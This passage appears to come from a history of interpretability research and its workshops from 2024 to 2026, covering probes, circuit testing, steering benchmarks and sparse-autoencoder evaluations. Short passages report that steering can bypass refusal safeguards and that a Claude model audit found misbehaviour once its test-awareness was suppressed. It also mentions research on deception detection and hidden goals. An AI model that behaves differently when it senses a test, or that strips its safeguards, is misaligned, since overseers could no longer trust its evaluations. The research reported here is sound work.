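The 2025 ICLR version of the paper has controls that help with the stronger objection. Park and colleagues found that shuffled word vectors also gave perpendicular concepts, because every mammal word is also an animal word. They then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, which breaks this overlap. The real concepts stayed perpendicular, while the shuffled ones had cosines of around −0.2, far from what chance would give. Related concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar vectors in the real model, but not after shuffling. The model's word vectors therefore seem to reflect the hierarchy, although right angles alone are poor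 evidence of it.

Later work supports this. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that the hierarchy is real and robust but can arise from how often words appear near one another, without exact right angles. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the original method can't handle a name like "Babe Ruth", which spans more than one unit of the model's vocabulary.

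### Second prize: reading an activation from similar inputs

A probe can only find information that a researcher has thought to look for. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, took a more open-ended approach, starting from the inputs that would have produced nearly the same activation. If f(x) is the activation for input x, and z is the activation under study, these inputs are the set

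B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

where D measures distance and ε is a threshold. Whatever the inputs in B have in common is the information that the activation holds. If they all have John as their subject and agree on nothing else, the activation encodes "the subject is John".

There are usually too many possible inputs to try them all, so Huang and colleagues trained a decoder, a second small transformer, to take an activation z and write inputs that might have produced it. They added noise to get more variety. To catch bad suggestions, they ran each input through the original model and measured how far its activation was from z.

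In the simplest example, a two-layer transformer counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because "v" occurs eight times before the bar. It answered 99.53% of test cases correctly. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, followed by a step where ordinary neurons process each position separately. The table shows one input in which the letter to count is "g" and the right answer is 3, with ε set at 10% of the length of z.

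| Activation under study | Inputs within the threshold | What the activation holds |
|---|---|---|
| At the "g" after the bar, after attention in layer 1 | "g" three times, and some with "g" four times | The letter, and roughly how many |
| At the same "g", after the neurons in layer 1 | "g" three times | The letter and the exact count |
| At the colon, in layer 2 | "g", "c", "m" or another letter three times | The count, with little trace of the letter |

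This shows the main steps of the algorithm. The model counts the letter in the first layer, the neurons make the count more distinct, and the second layer copies it to the colon. The model writes its answer there and no longer needs information about which letter it counted.

Huang and colleagues tested this explanation with activation patching. They changed one letter before the bar, which changed the right answer, and copied activations from the altered run into the original one. Copying the first layer's attention output at the "g" was enough to produce the whole change in the answer, as was copying the second layer's output at the colon. After they copied either one, copying the other made almost no difference, as expected if the count travels along a single path.

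They needed this check because, in each case study, they varied the threshold ε and settled on a value at which they could read coherent concepts from the results. Choosing ε this way leaves room for wishful thinking, since a researcher may find a plausible explanation whether or not the model uses it.

They also applied the method to the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Other researchers had used various tailored experiments to trace this circuit through 26 attention heads. InversionView led to the same account of what the heads' outputs contain. For one head, the inputs the decoder generated all had "Justin" as the recipient but otherwise varied, so the head was passing on that name.

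### The other winners: testing the tests

The same GPT-2 circuit did less well in the paper that won third prize. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduced three statistical tests, one for each property an ideal circuit should have: it should do the task as well as the full model, the rest of the model's performance without it should be unrelated to the full model's performance, and it should have no unnecessary connections.

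The last test needs a standard for judging whether a connection is unnecessary. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the path's connections, and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this many times to learn how much removing a useless connection typically changes the score, so that they could compare each real connection against that baseline.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two were synthetic, in models that researchers had built to contain a known mechanism, and these passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed two tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed one. The circuit for names failed all three, as did another GPT-2 small circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. About 20% of the connections in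 the names circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, could be removed without making the circuits less faithful. Both were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so researchers had found real mechanisms but included unnecessary connections.

This doesn't contradict InversionView. A head can carry the name "Justin" even if the circuit around it includes connections that the task doesn't need.

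*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), which received an honourable mention, gives a reason to be careful with all such experiments. If two components can each produce the right answer alone, removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will miss both. By the same reasoning, a connection that looks unnecessary in Shi and colleagues' third test may be a backup. Mueller also warns that component A may affect B, and B may affect C, without A affecting C, so a diagram built from separate pairs of components can mislead.

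The other honourable mention went to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which evaluates sparse autoencoders on models trained on board games. Unlike with chatbots, researchers know some of the features that a good autoencoder should find, because they know the state of the board at every move.

Three of the five winning papers were therefore mainly about whether the field's methods work. Kindermans, Adebayo and Hooker had asked the same question about saliency maps between 2017 and 2020.

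### What "mechanistic" means

Naomi Saphra, one of the workshop's panellists, wrote a paper that year with Sarah Wiegreffe about the field's name. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four ways people use the word "mechanistic". The last column of the table applies each to the invented case of a university linguist who trains a probe to find grammatical information in a language model.

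| Sense | What counts as mechanistic | Does the linguist's probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that explains outputs through causal mechanisms inside the model | Not without an intervention to show that the model uses the information |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the community that grew up around AI safety forums | No |
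| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

Some researchers want a stricter version of the narrow technical sense, in which an explanation must cover the whole path from input to output. That would exclude induction heads, one of the field's best-known findings, because they are only one part of the path.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion over the term "mechanistic interpretability" to its move from image models to language models. Chris Olah coined it in 2020, when he was working on image networks, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust. In image research this was a real difference. But researchers in natural language processing had been studying neurons, attention and activations for years, so the methods of Olah's group were much less novel when it turned to language models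 in 2021.

By then the newcomers also had their own forums, and it became hard to distinguish their work from other interpretability research by method. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that Nanda, in a 2022 guide, wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He classified activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique, which had used it to edit facts in a model. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher at MIT, remarked that the distinction seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network.

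The dispute over the label matters because the label affects who gets students, grants and an audience. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities concerned about AI risk had given millions of dollars to mechanistic research, and that many language researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" to take part in the discussion. Someone who took the word in its narrow cultural sense could reasonably have assumed from the workshop's title that it wasn't meant for them.

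The organisers tried to prevent this by defining the subject in their call as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms", often by examining weights and activations. Nanda said they would also welcome work that wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the definition still implies causal mechanisms but doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, so many people take it to cover any inspection of a model's internals.

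The organisers seem to have done so too, since they gave first prize to a paper by Park and colleagues on how word vectors are arranged at the model's last step. Park and colleagues wrote that they did not address the model's "internal" structure. They did calculate the effect of adding a concept vector, so the paper has a causal element, but it doesn't explain how the model computes anything.

Other parts of the call left less room for linguists. The organisers asked where mechanistic interpretability adds value in a fair comparison with "linear probing or finetuning baselines", which treats probing as a competing method. They also described representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's activations, as non-mechanistic. Probing and representation engineering would both be part of the field under the broad technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability".

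The organisers of the 2025 workshop chose a simpler criterion for submissions. *Submissions Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates, 2025) invites any paper that helps people use the internal states of neural networks to understand those networks, and promises an "expansive view" of what that includes.

Others define the term more narrowly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves it for explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace the process from cause to effect, and could turn out to be false, though it says other kinds of interpretability are useful too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, distinguishes the field partly by its "strong motivation towards AI safety". This criterion is the least helpful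 for a workshop, because two people could run the same experiment and only one would qualify, depending on whether concern about AI risk motivated them.

A strict definition is useful when someone claims to have found a mechanism, because readers then know what evidence to expect. The broad definition seems better for deciding who may submit a paper, because the linguist's probe might show where a circuit is even if it doesn't explain how the circuit works.

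### Did the workshop bring the two communities together?

The workshop's organisers wrote that much of the work on mechanistic interpretability still took place in "relatively disparate circles", with industry and academia each using slightly different notation and terms. Their reading list included both academic papers on activation patching from 2020 and 2021 and posts from the Alignment Forum.

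The speakers and panellists also came from mixed backgrounds. Geva and Geiger came from academic research on language, and Saphra had criticised the mechanistic community's habits. Saphra and Geiger were on the panel with Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases open language models, and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. David Bau and Asma Ghandeharioun gave talks, and Olah gave one remotely.

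The top prizes went mostly to university researchers. Park's team was from the University of Chicago, most of Shi's from Columbia, and Huang's mainly from Saarland University and EPFL in Switzerland. Mueller worked at Northeastern University and the Technion in Israel. Some of the winners also had ties to alignment. One of Shi's co-authors worked at FAR AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and both Park's and Shi's teams acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy. By 2024 a statistician could do this research with a safety funder's support without having started out on the forums.

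Mechanistic researchers were less likely to attend NLP events in return, though. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, had publicly asked them to submit to language conferences, and BlackboxNLP had put some of them on a panel in 2023. But in slides for BlackboxNLP in November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that members of the mechanistic community still rarely attended the workshop or the conferences that host it, "despite outreach". They give the ICML workshop as an example of that community's preference for creating new venues.

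The workshop reached beyond the alignment community by bringing academics into a venue that community had helped to create, but there is little sign that it drew many alignment researchers into academics' own venues. A language researcher who wanted to take part in 2024 had good reason to submit to ICML and describe the work as mechanistic.

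## Workshops on model interventions and actionable interpretability, 2024–2026

By December 2024, researchers who studied or changed a model's activations could present their work at NeurIPS without framing it as reverse engineering. Over the next two years, new workshops focused on other goals, such as controlling models, improving systems that people use, or describing models in terms from cognitive science. Speakers and organisers also disagreed about whether interpretability has to be useful.

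### Two workshops at NeurIPS 2024

The workshop on Foundation Model Interventions (MINT) took place on 15 December 2024. Its call for papers (MINT, 2024) listed three subjects: understanding foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks; intervening on their knowledge or behaviour; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a model by training only a few extra numbers. Most people wouldn't call fine-tuning interpretability, but it belongs on the list if the aim is control, because a company that wants a politer chatbot may not care whether it gets one by changing activations or by further training.

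According to NeurIPS, the final panel included Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda, who both organised the mechanistic interpretability workshop in Vienna that summer, and Jacob Steinhardt, who organised the reliability workshops of 2016. Six of the 33 posters had "steering" in their titles. Itamar Pres and colleagues gave a spotlight talk on how to evaluate steering reliably, a problem that became more prominent the following month.

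The same conference hosted Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future, the workshop meant to connect classical and modern research. The topics in Yadav's call ranged from mechanistic methods for language models to the ethical and legal need for "enforcing interpretable models in decision-making", which is close to what Rudin proposed in 2018. NeurIPS lists accepted papers by Rudin, Caruana and researchers who work on sparse autoencoders.

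A few people went beyond sharing a poster session and did research on both sides. Harsha Nori co-wrote Caruana's paper for this workshop and, seven months later at ICML, a poster on steering a language model's refusals with sparse autoencoders. The poster's co-authors also included Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, who had led the experiments on whether people can correct a model that prices apartments.

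### How steering works

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αw, where w is a direction of length 1 and α is the strength. A simple way to find w, called difference-in-means, is to average the model's activations on texts that contain a concept and subtract its average activations on texts that don't.

Suppose activations have only two entries. Two texts about the Golden Gate Bridge give (4, 3) and (2, 5), which average (3, 4). Two other texts give (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average (0, 0). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives w = (0.6, 0.8).

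This direction can detect the concept. Multiplying each activation by w, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives 4.8 and 5.2 for the bridge texts and −0.2 and 0.2 for the others.

It can also steer the model. Say the model is answering a question about pasta and has an activation of (1, 0). With α = 5 this becomes (4, 4), which is close to the activations for the bridge texts, so the answer may start to mention the bridge. With α = 50 it becomes (31, 40). The later layers have never received anything like this, so the model will probably write nonsense.

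### AxBench: steering compared with prompting

Prompting a model can also make it mention a bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and other ordinary methods. It cited Pres and colleagues' complaint that earlier benchmarks had covered only a few methods at toy scale. Geiger was one of the eight authors, so the test came from within the field.

The researchers steered two of Google's small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features. Another language model wrote 72 training texts containing each concept, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary responses. They then tested whether each method could work the concept into answers to everyday instructions. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths on five instructions and tested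 the best strength on another five.

A language model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. An answer about the pasta that mentions the bridge but is slightly clumsy might get 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. A fluent answer that describes the bridge but not the pasta gets 2, 0 and 2, for an overall score of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

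The table shows average results over the four layers. The detection scores are AUCs, for which guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | How it steers | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small change to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains a small change to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
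| Difference-in-means | Adds the difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of the feature with that label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction a classifier learned | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest, but still less than half the maximum. It did much better on the larger model, scoring about 1.07, while the best result for ReFT-r1, a method Wu and colleagues introduced, stayed at about 0.63. This gives some reason to expect prompting to lead by more on the much bigger models that people normally use.

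The linear probe detected concepts very well, so the model's activations evidently contained the information, but pushing them along the probe's direction was almost useless for steering. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose a better feature from each sparse autoencoder, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

LoReFT, which came second, complicates the conclusion that interpretability lost. Wu and colleagues counted it as a fine-tuning method, but Orgad, Barez and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, that findings from interpretability research inspired this kind of fine-tuning. On that view, an idea from interpretability beat LoRA, a standard engineering method.

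Wu and colleagues also acknowledged that the poor results for sparse autoencoders were at least partly due to bad labels. Software had produced the labels, which often described particular words and missed more abstract ideas. If a feature labelled "bridges" responds only to the word "bridge", adding it may produce repetition instead of a sensible answer about bridges. However, the benchmark took its concepts from these labels, which should have given the autoencoders an advantage.

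In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) developed this objection into a partial rebuttal. When they used supervised training to help select and label features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's score on AxBench, which suggests that the original comparison underestimated the features. But LoRA scored well below prompting in that comparison, and the method needs labelled examples, whereas part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders is that they find features without them.

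Another objection is that AxBench used ordinary instructions and did not test jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its rules. Wu and colleagues note that jailbreaks can get around prompts. A company might accept somewhat worse answers from a steered model if users could not override the intended behaviour, but researchers would still have to show that they couldn't. People who have a model's weights can also use steering to remove safeguards, and one poster at ICML in 2025 was about steering a model to bypass its refusals.

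### A workshop on usefulness

The first Workshop on Actionable Interpretability took place at ICML in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. Its organisers asked for comparisons of interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, like those in AxBench. They also wanted applications in fields such as healthcare and finance, model designs based on interpretability findings, and realistic benchmarks, and they invited papers that questioned whether actionability should be a goal.

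Thirteen of the 89 posters that ICML lists have a form of "steer" in their titles. The programme covered both meanings of safety. Some posters were about alignment safety topics, such as detecting deception or a model's awareness of being evaluated. Another was about demographic information that persists in models of X-rays, and Byron Wallace gave a talk called "What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?"

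*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* grew partly out of discussions at this workshop. Its authors include two of the four panellists, Fazl Barez and Naomi Saphra, and two of the invited speakers, Wallace and Eric Wong. Orgad and colleagues define interpretability work as actionable if it produces insights about a model "that inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". The action must be a decision that people would not have made otherwise. By this definition, the asthma rule was actionable in the 1990s, because it led Caruana's team not to use neural networks on pneumonia patients.

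Orgad and colleagues treat actionability as a matter of degree along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely researchers describe the action, and validation is how much evidence there is that it helps. Suppose a researcher finds that a language model uses patients' ethnicity when drafting plans for their care after hospital. Writing that the finding "could make medical AI fairer" is low on both dimensions. Naming the direction that engineers should remove, and its layer, is concrete but untested. To validate the action, the researcher could remove the direction, measure whether the plans become fairer without getting worse, and compare the result with telling the model to ignore ethnicity.

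The comparison at the end matters because, according to Orgad and colleagues, the field has been "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They give several reasons why so little of the research has reached this stage. Researchers can publish a new method without showing a use for it, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Many experiments test small models on predicting a single word. Most methods need access to a model's weights, but the powerful models that motivate much of the safety research are often proprietary.

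They still found examples of research that scored highly on both dimensions. In one, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to human players. In another, Anthropic analysed activations during a safety audit of one of its Claude models. Orgad and colleagues think interpretability is particularly valuable for alignment, because they doubt that testing a model's outputs can rule out hidden deception. But they reject the view that only safety should count as an actionable goal.

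They support their diagnosis with a figure from the 2025 workshop: for 21.8% of submissions, at least one reviewer explicitly said that the work was not actionable enough. It is hard to draw much from this number, though it is striking for a workshop with "actionable" in its name. If each paper had three reviewers, and each reviewer independently made this complaint about 8% of papers, about 22% of papers would receive it at least once (1 − 0.92³). Many of those papers would have had two reviewers who didn't object. On the other hand, reviewers may think that a paper has no practical use without saying so, and people who never thought of their work as useful probably didn't submit it.

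### What other researchers do with interpretability papers

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of influence in a larger study, *From Insights to Actions*. They built a network of 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at two leading language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, and surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis.

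Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Influential interpretability papers were cited mainly as background and less often for their methods. Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 papers from other areas that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and found that more than a third proposed a new method. But the most prominent work in other areas seems to have relied less on interpretability, since 28 of the 50 most-cited papers from those areas were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper.

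In the survey, 60% of respondents who didn't work in the subfield said it had given them research ideas. Respondents mostly agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without the subfield, but not impossible. People who worked in it rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did, perhaps because they know more of its papers, including the many that nobody uses.

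Orgad and colleagues cite this study as showing that the influence of interpretability is mostly conceptual, and that most citations don't credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva co-wrote both papers, but the study's own conclusion was more positive, that interpretability had a great impact on the field. The citation data can't show which reading is right, because a search engine sorted the citations into background, methods and results, and a paper cited as background may still have shaped the work. For example, a researcher might choose a new architecture because of an interpretability paper and mention that paper only in the introduction.

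The study also used a very broad definition, which included any paper that aims for a deeper understanding of language models or methods. Some of its examples of influence are datasets for measuring stereotypes, which other researchers used to develop ways of reducing bias. These datasets are useful, but we can learn little from them about whether anyone has a use for circuits or sparse autoencoders. Mosbach and colleagues didn't start from papers at ICML or NeurIPS, and they acknowledge that they may have missed influential mechanistic work on forums and company websites.

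### The case for understanding without a use

Some of the survey's respondents objected to its premise. One wrote that without interpretability "we're not doing science", and another that interpretability was cool and that this was enough. A panellist at the 2025 workshop was applauded for the same view, according to an attendee who works on additive models. When someone asked the panel how to make interpretability more interesting to researchers who don't consider it useful, the panellist said there was no need to convince them, and that anyone who didn't believe in scientific understanding could "go add more GPUs or something". Every panellist then admitted that the matter was more complicated.

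David Bau has made a more careful argument, which Orgad and colleagues discuss among the objections to their position. He defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues' own examples support him. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described some of a language model's layers as a memory that stores key-value pairs. They proposed no specific application, but others later built on the idea to edit facts in models. Research on induction heads likewise influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. But these are remembered successes, and we can't infer from them how many curiosity-driven projects led nowhere.

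Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree with Bau. They want researchers to keep track of practical results without abandoning work that has none yet. They also argue that applications are a good test of whether an insight is true, since a finding that changes a model's behaviour as predicted is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis.

The AxBench results show a limit to this argument. Failure to steer with a direction is good evidence against a claim that the direction controls a behaviour. But the linear probe detected concepts correctly and still couldn't be used to steer the model, so an insight about what a model represents may be right even if it is no use for steering.

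The attendee thought the workshop had neglected a different obstacle, the need for experts. Recognising what was wrong with the asthma pattern required medical knowledge, and Wong's talk described projects with specialists in astronomy and healthcare. If the attendee is right, finding a doctor willing to spend time on the problem will help more than better evaluation criteria.

The leading interpretability teams at companies have moved towards work with practical uses. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described its change of direction in 2025, in accounts including *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025). *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a shift at Anthropic towards present-day safety work.

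### Between behaviour and mechanism

CogInterp, the cognitive science workshop at NeurIPS on 7 December 2025, was closer to the scientific ideal. Its organisers wanted to describe the processes between a model's behaviour and its detailed mechanisms, much as cognitive scientists describe a person's reasoning without describing individual neurons. They were interested in how a model does a task as well as whether it can.

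The transformer that adds numbers on a circle illustrates three levels of description. A behavioural test shows that it gets the sums right, and a mechanistic study shows which weights and neurons it uses. The intermediate description is that it adds angles. This distinguishes it from the network that averages points, and would also apply to another network that carried out the same steps with different neurons.

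In their text for NeurIPS, the organisers invited psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists and philosophers, and did not mention safety. The workshop ran at the same time as the second mechanistic interpretability workshop, so people interested in both had to divide their day. In a talk earlier that week, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov recommended both workshops but pointed out that interpretability still hadn't solved many of the problems with language models. He wanted more automation, including AI agents, so that researchers could study models on the complex tasks people actually give them.

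### The move to COLM in 2026

The organisers scheduled the second actionability workshop for 9 October 2026 in San Francisco, at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), which began in 2024, rather than at ICML or NeurIPS. All seven organisers had co-written the position paper. Their description of the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026) called for work that goes "beyond theoretical analysis" and demonstrates concrete improvements in alignment, robustness and real-world applications. They also wanted to discuss why it is hard to turn interpretability research into practical results.

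COLM was a smaller conference, but it sold out with 3,000 people admitted, and it accepted 856 of 2,939 submissions (Klinger, 2026, *Conference Report*). It was a natural place to find people who build language models and might use interpretability research on them. Doctors, and researchers who work on scans or tables of patient records, had less reason to attend.

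## 2025–2026: the later mechanistic workshops and the dispute over ambitious and pragmatic aims

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025, six days before the second Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability met in San Diego. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also co-organised the workshop. NBC News' *At AI's biggest gathering, its inner workings remain a mystery* reports that on 5 December Leo Gao, OpenAI's head of interpretability, announced that he was committing further to the kind of research Nanda's team was moving away from.

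The two positions soon became known as pragmatic and ambitious. Pragmatic researchers start from a safety problem and use whatever method makes measurable progress on it, while ambitious researchers want a near-complete account of how a network computes its outputs. Many people had hoped that sparse autoencoders would serve both aims, but disappointing test results earlier in 2025 were a major cause of the split.

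### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's features against the concepts a language model really uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Most researchers had instead measured how closely an autoencoder reproduced the activations with only a few features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) wanted a test that was harder to pass without finding real concepts. They reasoned that if the features match real concepts, a probe that reads a few of them should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns than a probe that reads thousands of raw activations.

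They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball, and ran the texts through Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those features alone. They compared the results with those of five standard methods applied to the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network.

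With this many methods and datasets, autoencoders were bound to win sometimes by luck. The researchers therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They asked whether this person does better with autoencoder probes among the options. The extra option can hurt. For example, if the best ordinary probe has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on new data, while the autoencoder probe gets 0.91 and then 0.87, the practitioner picks the autoencoder probe and loses 0.02 in AUC on new data.

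For wrong labels and unfamiliar test data, where validation scores are a poor guide, they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight fall in the average score |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
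| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Unfamiliar test data | Eight tasks, some with the language changed | Often worse than logistic regression |

One of the eight tasks in the last row was to detect the phrase "living room" after training on English sentences. Among the eight features that best separated the training examples, one responded to living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the altered sentences by 0.024. The autoencoder probe had evidently picked up accidental patterns, which it was supposed to avoid.

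In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team recalls that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and kept finding promising results, which disappeared whenever they looked hard for a stronger baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a task closer to everyday safety work, detecting users' harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, some with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also added prompts that only look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

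A plain linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that an autoencoder only approximates the activations. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the approximation instead of the original, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder lost mostly information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts.

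The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, this was something nobody had thought to look for. The researchers cleaned the data, which presumably improved the linear probe too, so the final scores understate what the autoencoder contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such flaws with simpler methods.

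The two studies aren't independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. But AxBench came from a different group. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour. They mention a partial exception, a study by Bricken and colleagues on detecting biology-related misuse, in which autoencoders did slightly better when the probe could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt.

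In all these tests, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect and had, or could make, labelled examples of it. A supervised probe is hard to beat under those conditions, so the results are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors but weaker evidence against using them to find concepts nobody has named. Smith and colleagues drew roughly this conclusion. They stopped giving priority to basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them, but kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained failures.

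### The pragmatic position

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team partly blames its choice of metric for its slow progress in 2024. It had spent months making autoencoders more accurate for a given number of active features without knowing what the added accuracy would be useful for.

The team now begins with a "North Star", a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests. Since the models that matter most don't exist yet, it picks a proxy task, which is a related problem in a current model with a measurable result. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. It designs something more complicated only if those fail.

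The team's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and computed the difference between the model's activations on them. When they subtracted this difference from the activations while the model ran, the model misbehaved in about 8% of tests.

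This bears directly on alignment safety, because the auditors needed to know how the model would behave when it didn't recognise that it was being tested. The true rate may differ from 8%, since steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the tests and might have caused some misbehaviour by disrupting the model in other ways. Nanda's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

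The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet, and sparse autoencoders did no better than a direction derived from a single pair of prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the day after the announcement, Nanda said in cruder words that the field's ambitious reverse engineering had been useless for this problem.

A proxy task can also test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Researchers can also predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from behaving deceptively, then test that change. The team warns that people can get good at the proxy task without solving the real problem. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" might do very well on a benchmark but fail on a model that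 plans its lies more carefully.

The team still makes room for curiosity, but aims to limit exploration to two weeks. It then looks for an objective task to validate what it has found, and moves on if there isn't one.

The announcement also gives reasons for pessimism about complete reverse engineering. Autoencoders leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, so the experiment is hard to interpret. Models also increasingly reason at length and use outside tools, so there is more to explain than a single pass through the network. The team considers ambitious work one of several approaches worth trying, but thinks the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on a different one.

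Nanda's team admits that its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and says the key result of the Sonnet work was an application rather than understanding. But that July, Nanda signed a call for papers for the San Diego workshop (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025) that advance people's ability to use networks' internal states "to understand them". On a strict reading of that call, the Sonnet work, which is the team's favourite example, would not have qualified.

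### The ambitious reply

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a small clue, but together they can mislead the programmer. A debugger shows the program's state directly and may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would be most valuable for questions that outward behaviour can't settle, such as whether a model is scheming.

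His other argument is that engineers who don't know why an alignment method works can't tell when it will fail on future models. He compares this to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. An engineer who knows the cause has a better chance of noticing that the next version will break the fix.

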